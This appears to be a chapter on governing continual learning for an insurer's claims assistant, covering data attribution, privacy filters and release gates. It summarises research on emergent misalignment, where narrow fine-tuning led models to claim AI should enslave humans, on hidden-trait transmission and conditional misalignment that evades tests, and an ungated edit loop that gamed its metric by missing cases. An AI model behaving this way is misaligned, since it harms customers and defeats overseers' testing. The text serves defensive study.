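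The insurer can still keep an exact record of what went into each monthly adapter by storing, for every correction, the handler's identity, the original draft, the claimant's text it responded to, the supervisor's approval and the training run that used the correction. That record can prove that a correction was in the training data, but it can't show whether the correction caused a particular sentence in a letter three weeks later.

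Training-data attribution tries to estimate that causal link. The most direct definition compares two models, one trained with an example *z* and one trained without it:

effect(*z*, *q*) = loss(*q*, without *z*) − loss(*q*, with *z*)

Here *q* is the behaviour under investigation, such as a letter that wrongly waives the plumber's report, and loss measures how far the model is from producing it. A positive effect means the example made the behaviour more likely. Measuring the effect of each of a month's 3,000 corrections this way would take 3,000 extra training runs, and more to average out random variation between runs.

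Cheaper methods estimate the effect from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. If η is the size of a training step, one simple step on *z* reduces the loss on *q* by approximately

η × gradient(*q*) · gradient(*z*)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a toy model with two weights, gradients of (2, 1) and (1, −1) give 2 − 1 = 1, so a step of size 0.1 would reduce the loss on *q* by about 0.1. Adding up these estimates over the steps that used *z* gives a score for the example. Influence functions, a related method from statistics, also take account of how the loss curves around the final weights. Both are easier to calculate for a small adapter than for a full model, but both are approximations, and they become less reliable as training moves the weights further.

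The model owner can use these scores to decide where to look first. If the assistant starts waiving reports on large claims, the owner can rank the month's corrections by score, read the top 50 and look for a shared author or subject. The owner can then retrain the adapter without a suspicious group and see whether the behaviour disappears. This experiment provides much better evidence than the scores, and it is often practical for an adapter.

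Attribution can't reliably divide responsibility among similar examples. Suppose three handlers submit the same mistaken correction, and any two would be enough to teach the model the mistake. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a measured effect of zero, even though removing all three would fix the problem. An attacker who poisons a model through ratings can create the same difficulty by spreading the attack across many small contributions.

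The method also needs a question to start from, so an auditor who has never seen a backdoor operate has no *q* to investigate. The insurer can't trace a behaviour to the data its supplier used for the base model, because it doesn't have those examples to score.

The least-trusted-source rule offers little help after training. It would give the whole adapter the authority of the least trusted text among thousands of examples, which in practice means a claimant's email. The weights also don't preserve labels on individual claims, so the insurer has to check the source of each correction before it enters the training set.

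## What the model may not learn and what may not change

A correction can come from a trusted handler, with a complete record of its source, and still contain something the assistant should never learn. Suppose a handler adds to a draft that the customer can't move her furniture before the plumber arrives because she has multiple sclerosis. That sentence is necessary in her letter but not in the training data for the monthly adapter, which might memorise it and repeat it in a letter to somebody else.

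A protected category is a kind of content that a system may not learn, or a kind of behaviour that learning may not change, and the insurer needs categories of both kinds.

| Protected category | Kind | What the insurer wants to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Health and other sensitive personal data | Content | Training on a claimant's diagnosis |
| Children's data | Content | Saving the name of a child injured at a policyholder's home |
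| Client secrets | Content | Learning a shop's alarm layout from its burglary claim |
| Credentials | Content | Saving a password that a handler pasted into a chat |
| Refusals | Behaviour | Becoming willing to help a customer inflate a claim |
| Non-discrimination | Behaviour | Asking for more evidence from customers with foreign names |
| Access rules | Behaviour | Showing one customer's file to another |
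| The learning policy | Behaviour | Changing which corrections count |

A reviewer can look for barred content by reading an item before the assistant learns from it. Barred changes in behaviour are harder to find because they appear only when someone runs the updated assistant.

The assistant can still use content it is not allowed to learn from. For example, it can read a diagnosis in the claim file while drafting a letter, as long as the diagnosis does not enter its memory or weights afterwards.

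### Sensitive memories in current assistants

Anthropic divides sensitive information into two groups. The first includes health, race, religion, politics and gender identity, and Claude saves memories about these subjects only if the user turns on a setting that allows it. In an organisation, an owner has to permit the setting first. When the setting is on, Claude shows a notice whenever it saves such a memory, and it removes these memories if the user turns the setting off. Even if the user asks, Claude does not save information in the second group, which includes government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

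OpenAI relies more on the model's judgement. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says OpenAI steers ChatGPT away from remembering details such as health unless the user explicitly asks, and OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says this behaviour is trained. OpenAI's current help page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it. In healthcare and other regulated workspaces, OpenAI turns its newer memory feature off by default and tells customers not to enter protected health information when using it.

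Google aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters, such as health, when it uses data from a person's connected apps, but Gemini will discuss these matters if the user asks (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). Microsoft leaves the decision to the user, suggesting a temporary chat to keep highly sensitive information out of Copilot's memory.

An audit of real memories shows how a rule based on judgement can fail. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 people who had donated their ChatGPT data. About 65 per cent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, but 84 memories, from 46 people, were highly sensitive. The audit also found lists of prescribed drugs with their doses, and a database username with its password. Only 0.6 per cent of the memories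 showed any sign that the user had asked for them. Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that still needs manual checking.

More than a quarter of the users had memories that identified other people, including children's names and ages. An opt-in setting does not help those people, because the user cannot consent for them. This matters more at an insurer, where most of the sensitive facts a handler types are about a claimant. The insurer should apply its content rules to everyone an interaction mentions, whatever the handler's settings.

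Warnings could keep some sensitive information from being stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and presents a tool that predicts when a message could lead to a sensitive memory, alerts the user and suggests a rewording. A busy handler might ignore the alert, so the insurer also needs an automatic filter.

### Filtering before learning

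A pre-learning filter checks each interaction for protected content and removes or masks it before the system stores the interaction or trains on it. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes this kind of step for consumer chats that users allow the company to train on. Anthropic separates these chats from users' account details and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data.

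In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that can run on a laptop. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. The filter labels every token in a text as ordinary or as one of eight kinds of private information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software then masks the labelled text, deletes it or sends it to a person.

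OpenAI's (2026) model card for the filter reports that the filter caught 98.0 per cent of private tokens on a large synthetic benchmark, but only 79.5 per cent on a dataset of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions. Fine-tuning on a tenth of that dataset's available training examples raised the second figure to 96.0 per cent. The insurer would therefore need to label a sample of its own correspondence before relying on the filter.

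The filter caught 91.9 per cent of phone number tokens when a phrase such as "my home number" came just before the number, but only 31.8 per cent without such a clue. It also did worse in some languages, with an overall rate of 80.1 per cent on synthetic Hausa text compared with 93.1 per cent on Portuguese. An insurer that reported only an average could miss that some customers get less protection than others.

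None of the filter's eight labels covers health. If a letter stated that Ben Morgan has multiple sclerosis, the filter would probably mask his name but leave the diagnosis. The remaining text might still identify him if it also described him as the head teacher of a village school that flooded in March. The insurer would need a second classifier for health and its other barred topics.

Even a very accurate filter misses some protected content. Suppose the insurer has 1,000,000 interactions, of which 0.5 per cent contain protected content. A filter that catches 98 per cent of those and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the harmless ones would miss 100 interactions with protected content and remove 9,950 harmless ones.

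| | Protected | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 4,900 | 9,950 | 14,850 |
| Kept | 100 | 985,050 | 985,150 |

Two-thirds of the removed interactions are harmless because harmless interactions are much more common to begin with. If the catch rate fell to 79.5 per cent, 1,025 protected interactions would get through instead of 100.

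The calculation also treats each interaction as a single item. If a letter contains five private details and the filter has an independent 98 per cent chance of catching each one, it has a 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent, chance of catching all five. Around 480 of 5,000 such letters would still contain at least one private detail.

However, OpenAI warns that excessive redaction can remove context that reviewers and auditors need. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the original letter in its claims system, under the usual access controls, and filtering only the copy it uses for learning.

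The filter also has to run on the text that enters memory or training. Venkatachary explains that Google trains Gemini on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to answer those prompts, but not directly on a user's Gmail inbox. A filter applied only to the inbox would miss a sensitive inference that the model made later.

A filter lowers the expected number of protected items that get through, but it cannot guarantee that any particular item is safe. Even the lower number assumes that live correspondence resembles the text used to test the filter.

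### How narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Even a perfect content filter would not protect a model's behaviour, because training on one subject can change how the model acts on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

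The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and harmful advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1.

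The choice of questions affects these figures. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's rate was only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Training on secure code did not produce the same effect, nor did training on the insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers. A filter that checked only the code could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the one in which users had asked for insecure code.

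Another experiment used number sequences from a model that the researchers had told to be evil. The training data left out that instruction, but the numbers still produced some misalignment, especially when test questions had a similar format to the training examples. Many of the sequences included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter test in which training on a misaligned model's number sequences could still cause misalignment, even with 34 such numbers removed. A claims assistant's training data can include much text that an earlier version drafted, so screening it for forbidden topics may not be enough.

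Refusal tests can also miss the problem, because the models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. There also seems to be no safe point at which to stop training. In experiments with a 32-billion-weight coding model, signs of misalignment kept growing after about 40 training steps, while the model was still getting better at its coding task.

### What later experiments found

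Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations has also produced emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, in one test, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty then lowered the rate to between 20 and 25 per cent, which is still far too high for a product.

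Models differ widely in how easily they change. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each result for eight kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, they measured how much of the remaining room for deterioration the training had used up:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model discriminated in 10 per cent of its answers before training and 28 per cent afterwards, Δ would be (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.2. The average Δ across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Training on matched harmless data produced almost no change.

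The insurer should test its supplier's base model before training on top of it, because model size did not predict the result. A good score can also be misleading. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8-27B barely changed because the adapter did not reach much of its unusual architecture, and Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

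The most worrying result for a claims assistant concerns discrimination. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of zero on the eight questions researchers usually use but a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination, which an insurer using only those questions would have missed. Testing refusals alone would not have revealed the full problem either, because no model's average refusal rate changed by more than 6.3 percentage points.

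Some apparent remedies only hide the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three: mixing bad training data with harmless data, fine-tuning afterwards on examples of good conduct, and adding a prompt during training that accounts for the bad behaviour. After any of the three, a model could look safe in ordinary tests but still be misaligned when a prompt contained certain cues. According to the paper, these cues can be hard to predict.

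In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule used to fine-tune a model on a narrow task. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. But they could predict some of the later misalignment from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, which might eventually help a model owner choose which questions to test first.

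### Training on whatever users bring

A developer who trains a model before release can choose the tasks, check what the model learned from them and drop the ones that caused trouble. When a model trains on live use, customers and employees supply the tasks to get their work done. Some of that work rewards bad conduct. For example, an assistant trained on how quickly its letters closed claims might learn to discourage valid ones. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this habit could spread to unrelated answers. The developer therefore loses control over how the model generalises, even if every user acts honestly.

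This argument does not show how often the problem would occur. The experiments used concentrated sets of bad examples, most of them at least partly synthetic, while most corrections from competent handlers should be sound. In one of Nadaf's tests, training on bad data from four subjects made 26.9 per cent of answers broadly misaligned. The figure was 1.0 per cent for the same amount of harmless data spread in the same way, so varied training data does not seem dangerous in itself.

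The insurer also has more control than it would with a fully automatic system, because supervisors review each training example. But they check whether each correction suits the claim, which does not tell them what a month of corrections will teach the model about its role. The insurer needs ways to limit what training can change in the model, as well as what data it can use.

### Learning only in text

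The simplest limit is to keep every weight fixed and let the assistant learn only through text that people can read. If the insurer emptied the memory and restored the original instructions, it would have the same assistant it tested. Staff could also search the stored text for diagnoses or passwords that the filter missed and delete them, which they cannot reliably do with weights.

This works only if people can see everything the assistant has stored. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, so a supervisor who approved the summary would not have approved the whole memory. Anthropic lists by topic everything Claude remembers about a user, and the user can open each topic.

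An assistant's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. For example, a note that described customers from one postcode as likely fraudsters could make the assistant treat them differently. The insurer still has to review such notes and test the assistant with them in place.

It would also give up some performance, since in the CLaaS experiment training an adapter worked far better than supplying examples as text. The insurer might accept that loss for customer letters if it can't find an adapter that preserves the protected behaviour.

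### Frozen and trainable parts

The insurer can always restore the supplier's frozen base model by removing the adapter, but the model may lose some of its good behaviour while the adapter is in use. Domingues and colleagues trained adapters in all their experiments and still found large changes in several models.

Researchers have also put safety training into an adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the directions in which such an adapter changed a model with the main directions the model already used. The similarity was usually below 0.1, where zero means no overlap, but generally above 0.4 when the researchers trained all the weights instead. This helps explain how an adapter can make a model safer without making it much worse at other tasks.

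The insurer could therefore keep one frozen adapter for safety and train another for claims. For a table of weights W, the assistant would use

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ is the safety adapter and B₂A₂ is the claims adapter. The weakness is that the model uses only the sum. If training moved B₂A₂ towards −B₁A₁, the claims adapter would cancel the safety adapter without altering any of its numbers. The low similarity that the researchers measured does not rule this out, because it concerns the safety adapter and the base model.

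The insurer can enforce some protected behaviour in software that the assistant cannot edit, so that it does not depend on the model's weights. If the claims database checks a customer's identity before it releases a file, no change to the adapter can make the database release another customer's file. The insurer can protect payment limits and the allow-list in the same way. This assumes that the assistant has no other route to the same data, such as a tool that logs in with an administrator's password.

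Refusals and fair treatment are harder to enforce outside the model. Ordinary code can block a payment over £200, but it can't easily recognise every polite request to exaggerate a loss or every letter that treats a customer with unfair suspicion.

### Removing part of the gradient

A more selective method lets the adapter learn but prevents it from moving in directions that would affect protected behaviour. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use it for a related purpose. Adapted to the insurer's needs, it would have four steps:

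1. Collect small sets of examples of the protected behaviour, such as requests to inflate a claim with suitable refusals.
2. Calculate the gradient of the model's loss on each set. Together, these gradients define the protected subspace, which contains every direction that a combination of them can produce.
3. Convert the gradients into vectors that have a length of 1 and are at right angles to each other, dropping any that add almost nothing new. These vectors are the columns of a matrix U.
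4. For each batch of ordinary training data, calculate the gradient g and replace it with g′ = g − UUᵀg.

Uᵀg gives the component of the ordinary gradient g along each protected direction. Multiplying the result by U gives the part of g that lies in the protected subspace, and the formula subtracts that part.

Suppose a model has two weights and one protected direction, with U = (0.6, 0.8) as a column and g = (2, 1). Then Uᵀg = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the protected part of g is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this from g leaves g′ = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the protected direction because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.

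For a very small training step, the loss on the protected examples should therefore stay almost the same. This guarantee is only first-order, so it doesn't account for how the gradient changes as the weights move. If the loss on refusals rises with the square of the distance from the starting point, a hundred equal steps in one direction would raise it 10,000 times as much as one step. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by recalculating U at regular intervals.

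The guarantee can also fail because many training algorithms rescale each entry of the gradient before they change the weights. Rescaling can turn the update back towards the protected subspace, so an engineer would need to check the final update as well as the gradient.

Sun and colleagues protected general abilities, such as reasoning and truthfulness, during safety training. A two-stage training process raised the average gain across their safety and ability tests from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The insurer wants to do the reverse and protect safety while the assistant learns about claims. The mathematics is the same, but these results do not show that a few sets of refusals would capture everything the insurer means by safe behaviour.

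Nadaf's experiments show how much depends on the choice of U. Nadaf ran a 14-billion-weight model on identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, gave a set of "persona" directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. But the model also stopped showing the narrow behaviour the fine-tune was meant to teach. That behaviour was giving bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would also remove useful skills.

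Removing the persona directions from the weight gradient barely changed broad misalignment, which was 26.6 per cent with the projection and 26.7 per cent without it. The gradient and activation tests trained different parts of the model, so their results are not directly comparable. Nadaf also took the protected directions from activations, while Sun and colleagues calculate theirs from gradients on examples they want to preserve. The result shows that a projection can work as designed and still allow the harmful behaviour to develop, but it does not disprove the formula.

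Nadaf tried three edits to the model's weights after training, and none removed the misalignment. The insurer should therefore treat gradient projection as an extra precaution and still test every adapter for each protected behaviour.

### When protection preserves unfair treatment

A ban on learning from sensitive attributes can stop an insurer from correcting discrimination. Suppose the assistant asks 30 per cent of disabled claimants for extra evidence, but only 15 per cent of other claimants with similar losses. If the insurer deletes every mention of disability, it can't calculate either figure. The assistant may still treat the two groups differently because of related details, such as a reference to a carer.

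*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course chapter on AI systems that use personal data, gives the example of an audit that finds a facial recognition system fails more often on people with darker skin. The developers could retrain the system on more diverse data or adjust its thresholds. Either way, someone needs to know which group each person in the test data belongs to.

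A complete ban on remembering health and disability data can also harm individual customers. A blind customer may want the assistant to remember that she needs letters her screen reader can read, and under a ban she would have to explain this every time. Anthropic gives a similar reason for letting users opt in to sensitive memories, using the example of a gluten allergy that matters when Claude suggests recipes.

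The insurer can answer much of this objection by using different rules for auditing and learning. A few auditors could keep sensitive attributes in a separate dataset and use them to compare how the assistant treats different groups. If they found a problem, they could choose training examples to correct it, then remove the attributes from those examples before training. This still uses sensitive data, so it needs a stated purpose, approval from someone outside the model team and a lawful basis.

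Some corrections make no sense without the attribute. If the assistant keeps telling deaf customers to phone the claims line, deleting the word "deaf" from the handler's correction also removes the reason for it. The supervisor could instead add a general rule to the team instructions, such as to ask all customers how they prefer to be contacted.

Freezing protected behaviour also preserves its existing faults. Gradient projection removes movement along the protected directions, whether it would make the assistant more or less fair. For non-discrimination, the insurer should set a minimum standard and allow improvements above it. One way to do this is to apply the projection only when a training step would increase the loss on the fairness examples. Those examples have to show how the assistant ought to treat people, so the insurer can't simply copy them from its past decisions.

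## Testing and approving an update before users meet it

Each new adapter starts as a candidate update, which the insurer has trained but not yet released to customers or handlers. Before release, it must pass a gate (a set of tests and approvals), no matter how the insurer protected the assistant's behaviour during training.

### Working and serving versions

A gate requires two copies of the assistant. The working version learns, while the serving version answers customers and handlers and stays fixed until a candidate replaces it. The CLaaS prototype did not separate the two.

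Xie (2026), in *SoftModel*, builds a small neural network around this separation, with three operations:

- **Commit** scores both versions on recent labelled examples that the model never trains on. The working version replaces the serving version only if its score is strictly higher.
- **Reset** throws away what the working version has learned in the current session.
- **Rollback** puts an earlier serving version back into use.

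In one test on a series of image-recognition tasks, Xie gave the gate only clones with nothing useful to add. The gate rejected them in all ten runs, and the final scores exactly matched those of a model that was given none. This was an easy test, since a clone that adds nothing can at best tie.

Xie also points out that the person who teaches the model can add examples to its test data, so a dishonest teacher could make a bad update pass. The insurer should therefore not let the handlers who supply corrections also supply the test cases. Xie notes too that rollback skips the gate. This is useful in an emergency, but somebody could restore a version with a known fault.

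Software teams often call the serving version the champion and the candidate a challenger. *Scale and Selection* (2026) used an AI agent to rewrite the harness of a robot-control agent, and compared accepting every revision with accepting only those that beat the champion on the same cases. The robot-control agent got worse within ten rounds when every revision was accepted, but improved over thirty rounds when revisions had to beat the champion. In the largest version of the second test, success on the training tasks rose from 41 to 60 per cent, although only 8 of the 30 challengers won.

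### Adapting a model of reactor equipment

In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) tested the champion–challenger pattern on recordings from a laboratory loop built from the main parts of a nuclear reactor's cooling system. Their model read the last 60 seconds of sensor data and forecast the next 10. They trained it on one set of operating conditions, then gave it recordings of two others.

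The champion kept forecasting while challengers trained in the background. To replace the champion, a challenger had to reduce the average error by at least 0.02 without getting worse on any of five other measures, which covered large errors and physically implausible forecasts. In some runs, language model agents diagnosed problems and suggested which challengers to train. They could advise against promoting a challenger, but the final decision followed fixed rules.

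| How the model adapted | Average error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.06 |
| Scheduled background retraining | 6.96 |
| Fixed rules only | 6.54 |
| Background retraining, with five agents reviewing every step | 5.72 |

The five-agent system replaced its champion 13 times across all its runs. The final champions' average error on the original training data also fell, from 2.91 to 1.96, so they had not lost accuracy under the old conditions.

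Each average comes from only six runs (three random starts on each of two recordings). The five-agent system clearly beat the unadapted model, but the results for the different ways of adapting overlapped too much to show that the agents improved on fixed rules. The forecasting task is also unusually easy to monitor, because the sensors show within ten seconds whether a forecast was right, while the insurer may wait months to learn whether a letter was right.

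### From proposal to release

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an update four states: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. For the insurer's November adapter, the route would have six steps:

1. **Propose.** Supervisors approve the month's corrections, and the model owner trains an adapter on them.
2. **Freeze.** Software records a fingerprint of the adapter. If anybody changes it after this, it becomes a new candidate and starts again.
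3. **Audit.** Evaluators who did not train the adapter run the tests.
4. **Approve.** The supervisors read the results and decide whether to release it.
5. **Canary.** The adapter drafts a small share of real letters, under a stopping rule that the insurer wrote beforehand.
6. **Commit.** If the canary goes well, the adapter becomes the serving version, and the insurer keeps the old one.

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes a similar process that includes a simulation. In its hypothetical example, a hospital runs a new diagnostic rule on five years of past cases to see whether it would have caused more false alarms. The insurer could test an update on old claims in the same way. *CARE* (2026), a system for customer-service agents, first tests each candidate on a fixed set of simulated conversations,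 then inspects the transcripts for bad answers. It compares the candidate with the current version online only after these checks.

A canary is better at catching obvious failures than small ones. If the insurer sends 2,000 letters a day and the candidate drafts 5 per cent of them, that is 100 a day. Collecting the 3,900 letters discussed below would take 39 days.

Some harm also happens before the canary stops. In one simulation in *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), the system rolled back a bad candidate only after a loss of 1.2 per cent. The insurer can restore an old adapter but cannot unsend a letter that wrongly refused a claim. For riskier changes, it could start in shadow mode, where the candidate drafts letters that nobody sends.

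### The acceptance rule

Lonkar's acceptance rule has four conditions. Let Δᵣ be the candidate's score on measure *r* minus the score of the version it is compared with. The candidate passes if:

- Δᵣ ≥ δᵣ for at least one target measure, where δᵣ is the smallest improvement worth having;
- Δᵣ ≥ −εᵣ for every protected measure, where εᵣ is the largest fall the organisation will tolerate;
- every mandatory check passes;
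- the audit sample is fresh, meaning that evaluators drew it after freezing the candidate and nobody used it to build or tune the candidate.

The insurer has to set δ and ε before it sees any results. Target measures compare the candidate with the current serving version, while protected measures compare it with the baseline so that a series of small permitted losses cannot add up unnoticed.

Mandatory checks are pass or fail, and a good score elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. One of the insurer's checks would be that the assistant never opens another customer's file. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a release gate for a small self-trained model, adds the sensible rule that a check nobody ran counts as failed.

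The size of the sample determines how small a change the tests can detect. For a measure that is a percentage, a common approximation for the number of cases per version is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7. It gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none.

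Suppose the insurer wants to detect a fall in correct refusals from 98 to 97 per cent. Then *p* = 0.975 and *d* = 0.01, so *n* ≈ 16 × 0.975 × 0.025 / 0.0001 = 3,900 cases for each version. Detecting a fall of half a point would require about 14,100 cases for each version, and a fall of five points would require about 275.

The table gives invented results for the November adapter, with 3,900 separate cases per version for each measure. The lower limit is the bottom of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence range. Changes and limits are in percentage points.

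| Measure | Comparison version | November adapter | Change | Lower limit | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: drafts acceptable without edits | 62.0% | 66.0% | +4.0 | +2.2 | At least +2 |
| Protected: correct refusals | 98.0% | 97.5% | −0.5 | −1.1 | At least −1 |
| Protected: letters that explain how to complain | 99.0% | 99.1% | +0.1 | −0.3 | At least −1 |

A gate based only on the observed changes would accept this adapter. Lonkar's test requires the lower limit to meet the margin, so the adapter fails on correct refusals. The evidence neither proves nor rules out that refusals got worse by more than a point. Lonkar calls such a result inconclusive and keeps the current version in service. Evaluators may collect more cases only if they planned to in advance, because otherwise they could keep adding cases until the adapter passed.

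Lonkar's design tests both versions on the same cases, which makes the comparison more precise. If the two versions differed on only 2 per cent of the refusal cases, about 1,560 shared cases could be enough to detect a one-point fall. With 3,900 shared cases and the scores in the table, the lower limit would be about −0.9, and the November adapter would pass.

### A gate that allows only harness edits

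In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) argues that a regulated lender should let its AI agents change their harness but not their weights, because a supervisor can review and reverse each edit to the harness.

Akhtyamov tested a gate for such edits in a simulation of compliance checks on borrowers. A program flagged or cleared each case based on who owned the company and what kind of warning its name had triggered. Partway through, the legal rule became narrower, so the old harness flagged too many cases. A search program then proposed edits, and the gate accepted each one that was statistically likely to reduce the targeted error and introduced errors in no more than 0.5 per cent of previously correct answers.

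Over 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the accepted edits increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov also ran the system with a weaker test, which accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent work. This version accepted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. In 49 runs it ended up missing more than 10 per cent of the cases it should have flagged.

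The weaker test failed because the simulated analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5 per cent of cleared ones, so they saw all the false alarms but few of the missed cases. An edit that stopped the program from flagging anything therefore looked like an improvement. In one set of runs, both systems brought false alarms down to 2.0 per cent, but the ungated one missed 79.7 per cent of the cases it should have flagged, while the gated one missed 1.8 per cent. The insurer similarly doesn't hear about some mistaken refusals, because the customers accept them and never complain.

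The gate also rejected good edits. When Akhtyamov left the old rule's answers in the test data, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 proposals of the exactly correct harness. If the insurer raises its threshold for a plumber's report from £500 to £1,000, it has to update the expected answers before it tests anything. Even with the right answers, the 0.5 per cent tolerance blocked the correct edit in five of the ten hardest runs. With a 1 per cent tolerance, the correct edit passed in all ten, and no harmful edit got through.

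No language model took part, and the search program's library already contained the correct repair. The separate past cases came from the same stream as the gate's own test data, so Akhtyamov considers the zero a weak result. The contrast with the ungated system is better evidence.

Acceptance checks can also improve final performance, though not always. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) removed different checks from a system that edits its own skills. Without a test on held-out tasks, one model's score in a simulated household fell from 86.6 to 76.9 per cent. But on a search task, a stronger model scored 91.1 per cent without that test and 88.1 per cent with it.

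### Trying the cheapest change first

Tantular Cyber is an open-source tool that looks for security flaws in computer code. Ordinary scanning software decides what counts as a flaw, and a small language model only explains the findings. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, found that only 57 per cent of the explanations stuck to the evidence the model had seen. Their plan for improving it is a ladder of four kinds of change:

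1. Rewrite the prompt or adjust how the model generates text.
2. Change the evidence and context that the model sees.
3. Train a LoRA adapter.
4. Edit the weights directly.

Each cycle starts with the simplest change and tries a more complex one only after tests show that the simpler one was not enough. A weight edit must score higher than both a prompt change and an adapter on the same test items. For the insurer, this would mean trying a sentence in the team instructions before training the £500 rule into everyone's adapter.

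A candidate update must pass several checks before its quality scores count. These include confirming that it leaks no planted secrets and leaves the scanner's findings byte-for-byte identical. The proposer sees only development data, while an independent evaluator holds the test data. A review board decides whether to release the update. The researchers fix their hypotheses, margins and analysis before running a candidate so that they can't later choose whichever measure happened to improve.

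An earlier change that shortened the prompt shows why the choice of measure matters. It seemed to raise the share of explanations based on the evidence from 56 to 72 per cent. But the scoring had left out 8 of the 80 explanations, which cited no evidence. Counting them as failures reduced the new figure to 65 per cent. The shorter prompt also produced worse advice on fixing flaws, so the researchers rejected it.

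Ghifiardi and Rachman also had trouble with the model files. During one comparison, the software that ran the models automatically replaced two of the files. They now plan to check a model's fingerprint before and after every response. An insurer that rents its base model should ask for the same assurance, because a test result is of little use if the supplier changes the model halfway through the test. Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet run their improvement cycle, so nobody knows how well it works.

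### Harms that the tests miss

Pre-release testing can only measure what its designers thought to test. For example, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Averages can hide harm even when the test includes the right cases. Suppose a new adapter fixes 60 letters and spoils 40 that used to be correct. The average improves, but 40 customers would now get a wrong answer. *SAGE* (2026) compares two versions item by item and gives losses more weight than gains, which makes it harder for such an update to pass.

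Item-by-item comparison does not help if the sample contains too few of the people affected. If disabled claimants make up 5 per cent of the insurer's 3,900 test cases, only 195 cases concern them. That is roughly enough to detect a fall from 98 to 92 per cent, but not a fall of one or two points. The insurer would have to add more of these cases. Lonkar also warns that an average can dilute a rare catastrophe, and recommends a separate hard limit for such events.

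### Using the same test again

New test cases are expensive, so organisations are tempted to reuse a test set. If a worthless update has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent worthless updates will pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The risk is higher when developers use the results to adjust the next update to suit the test.

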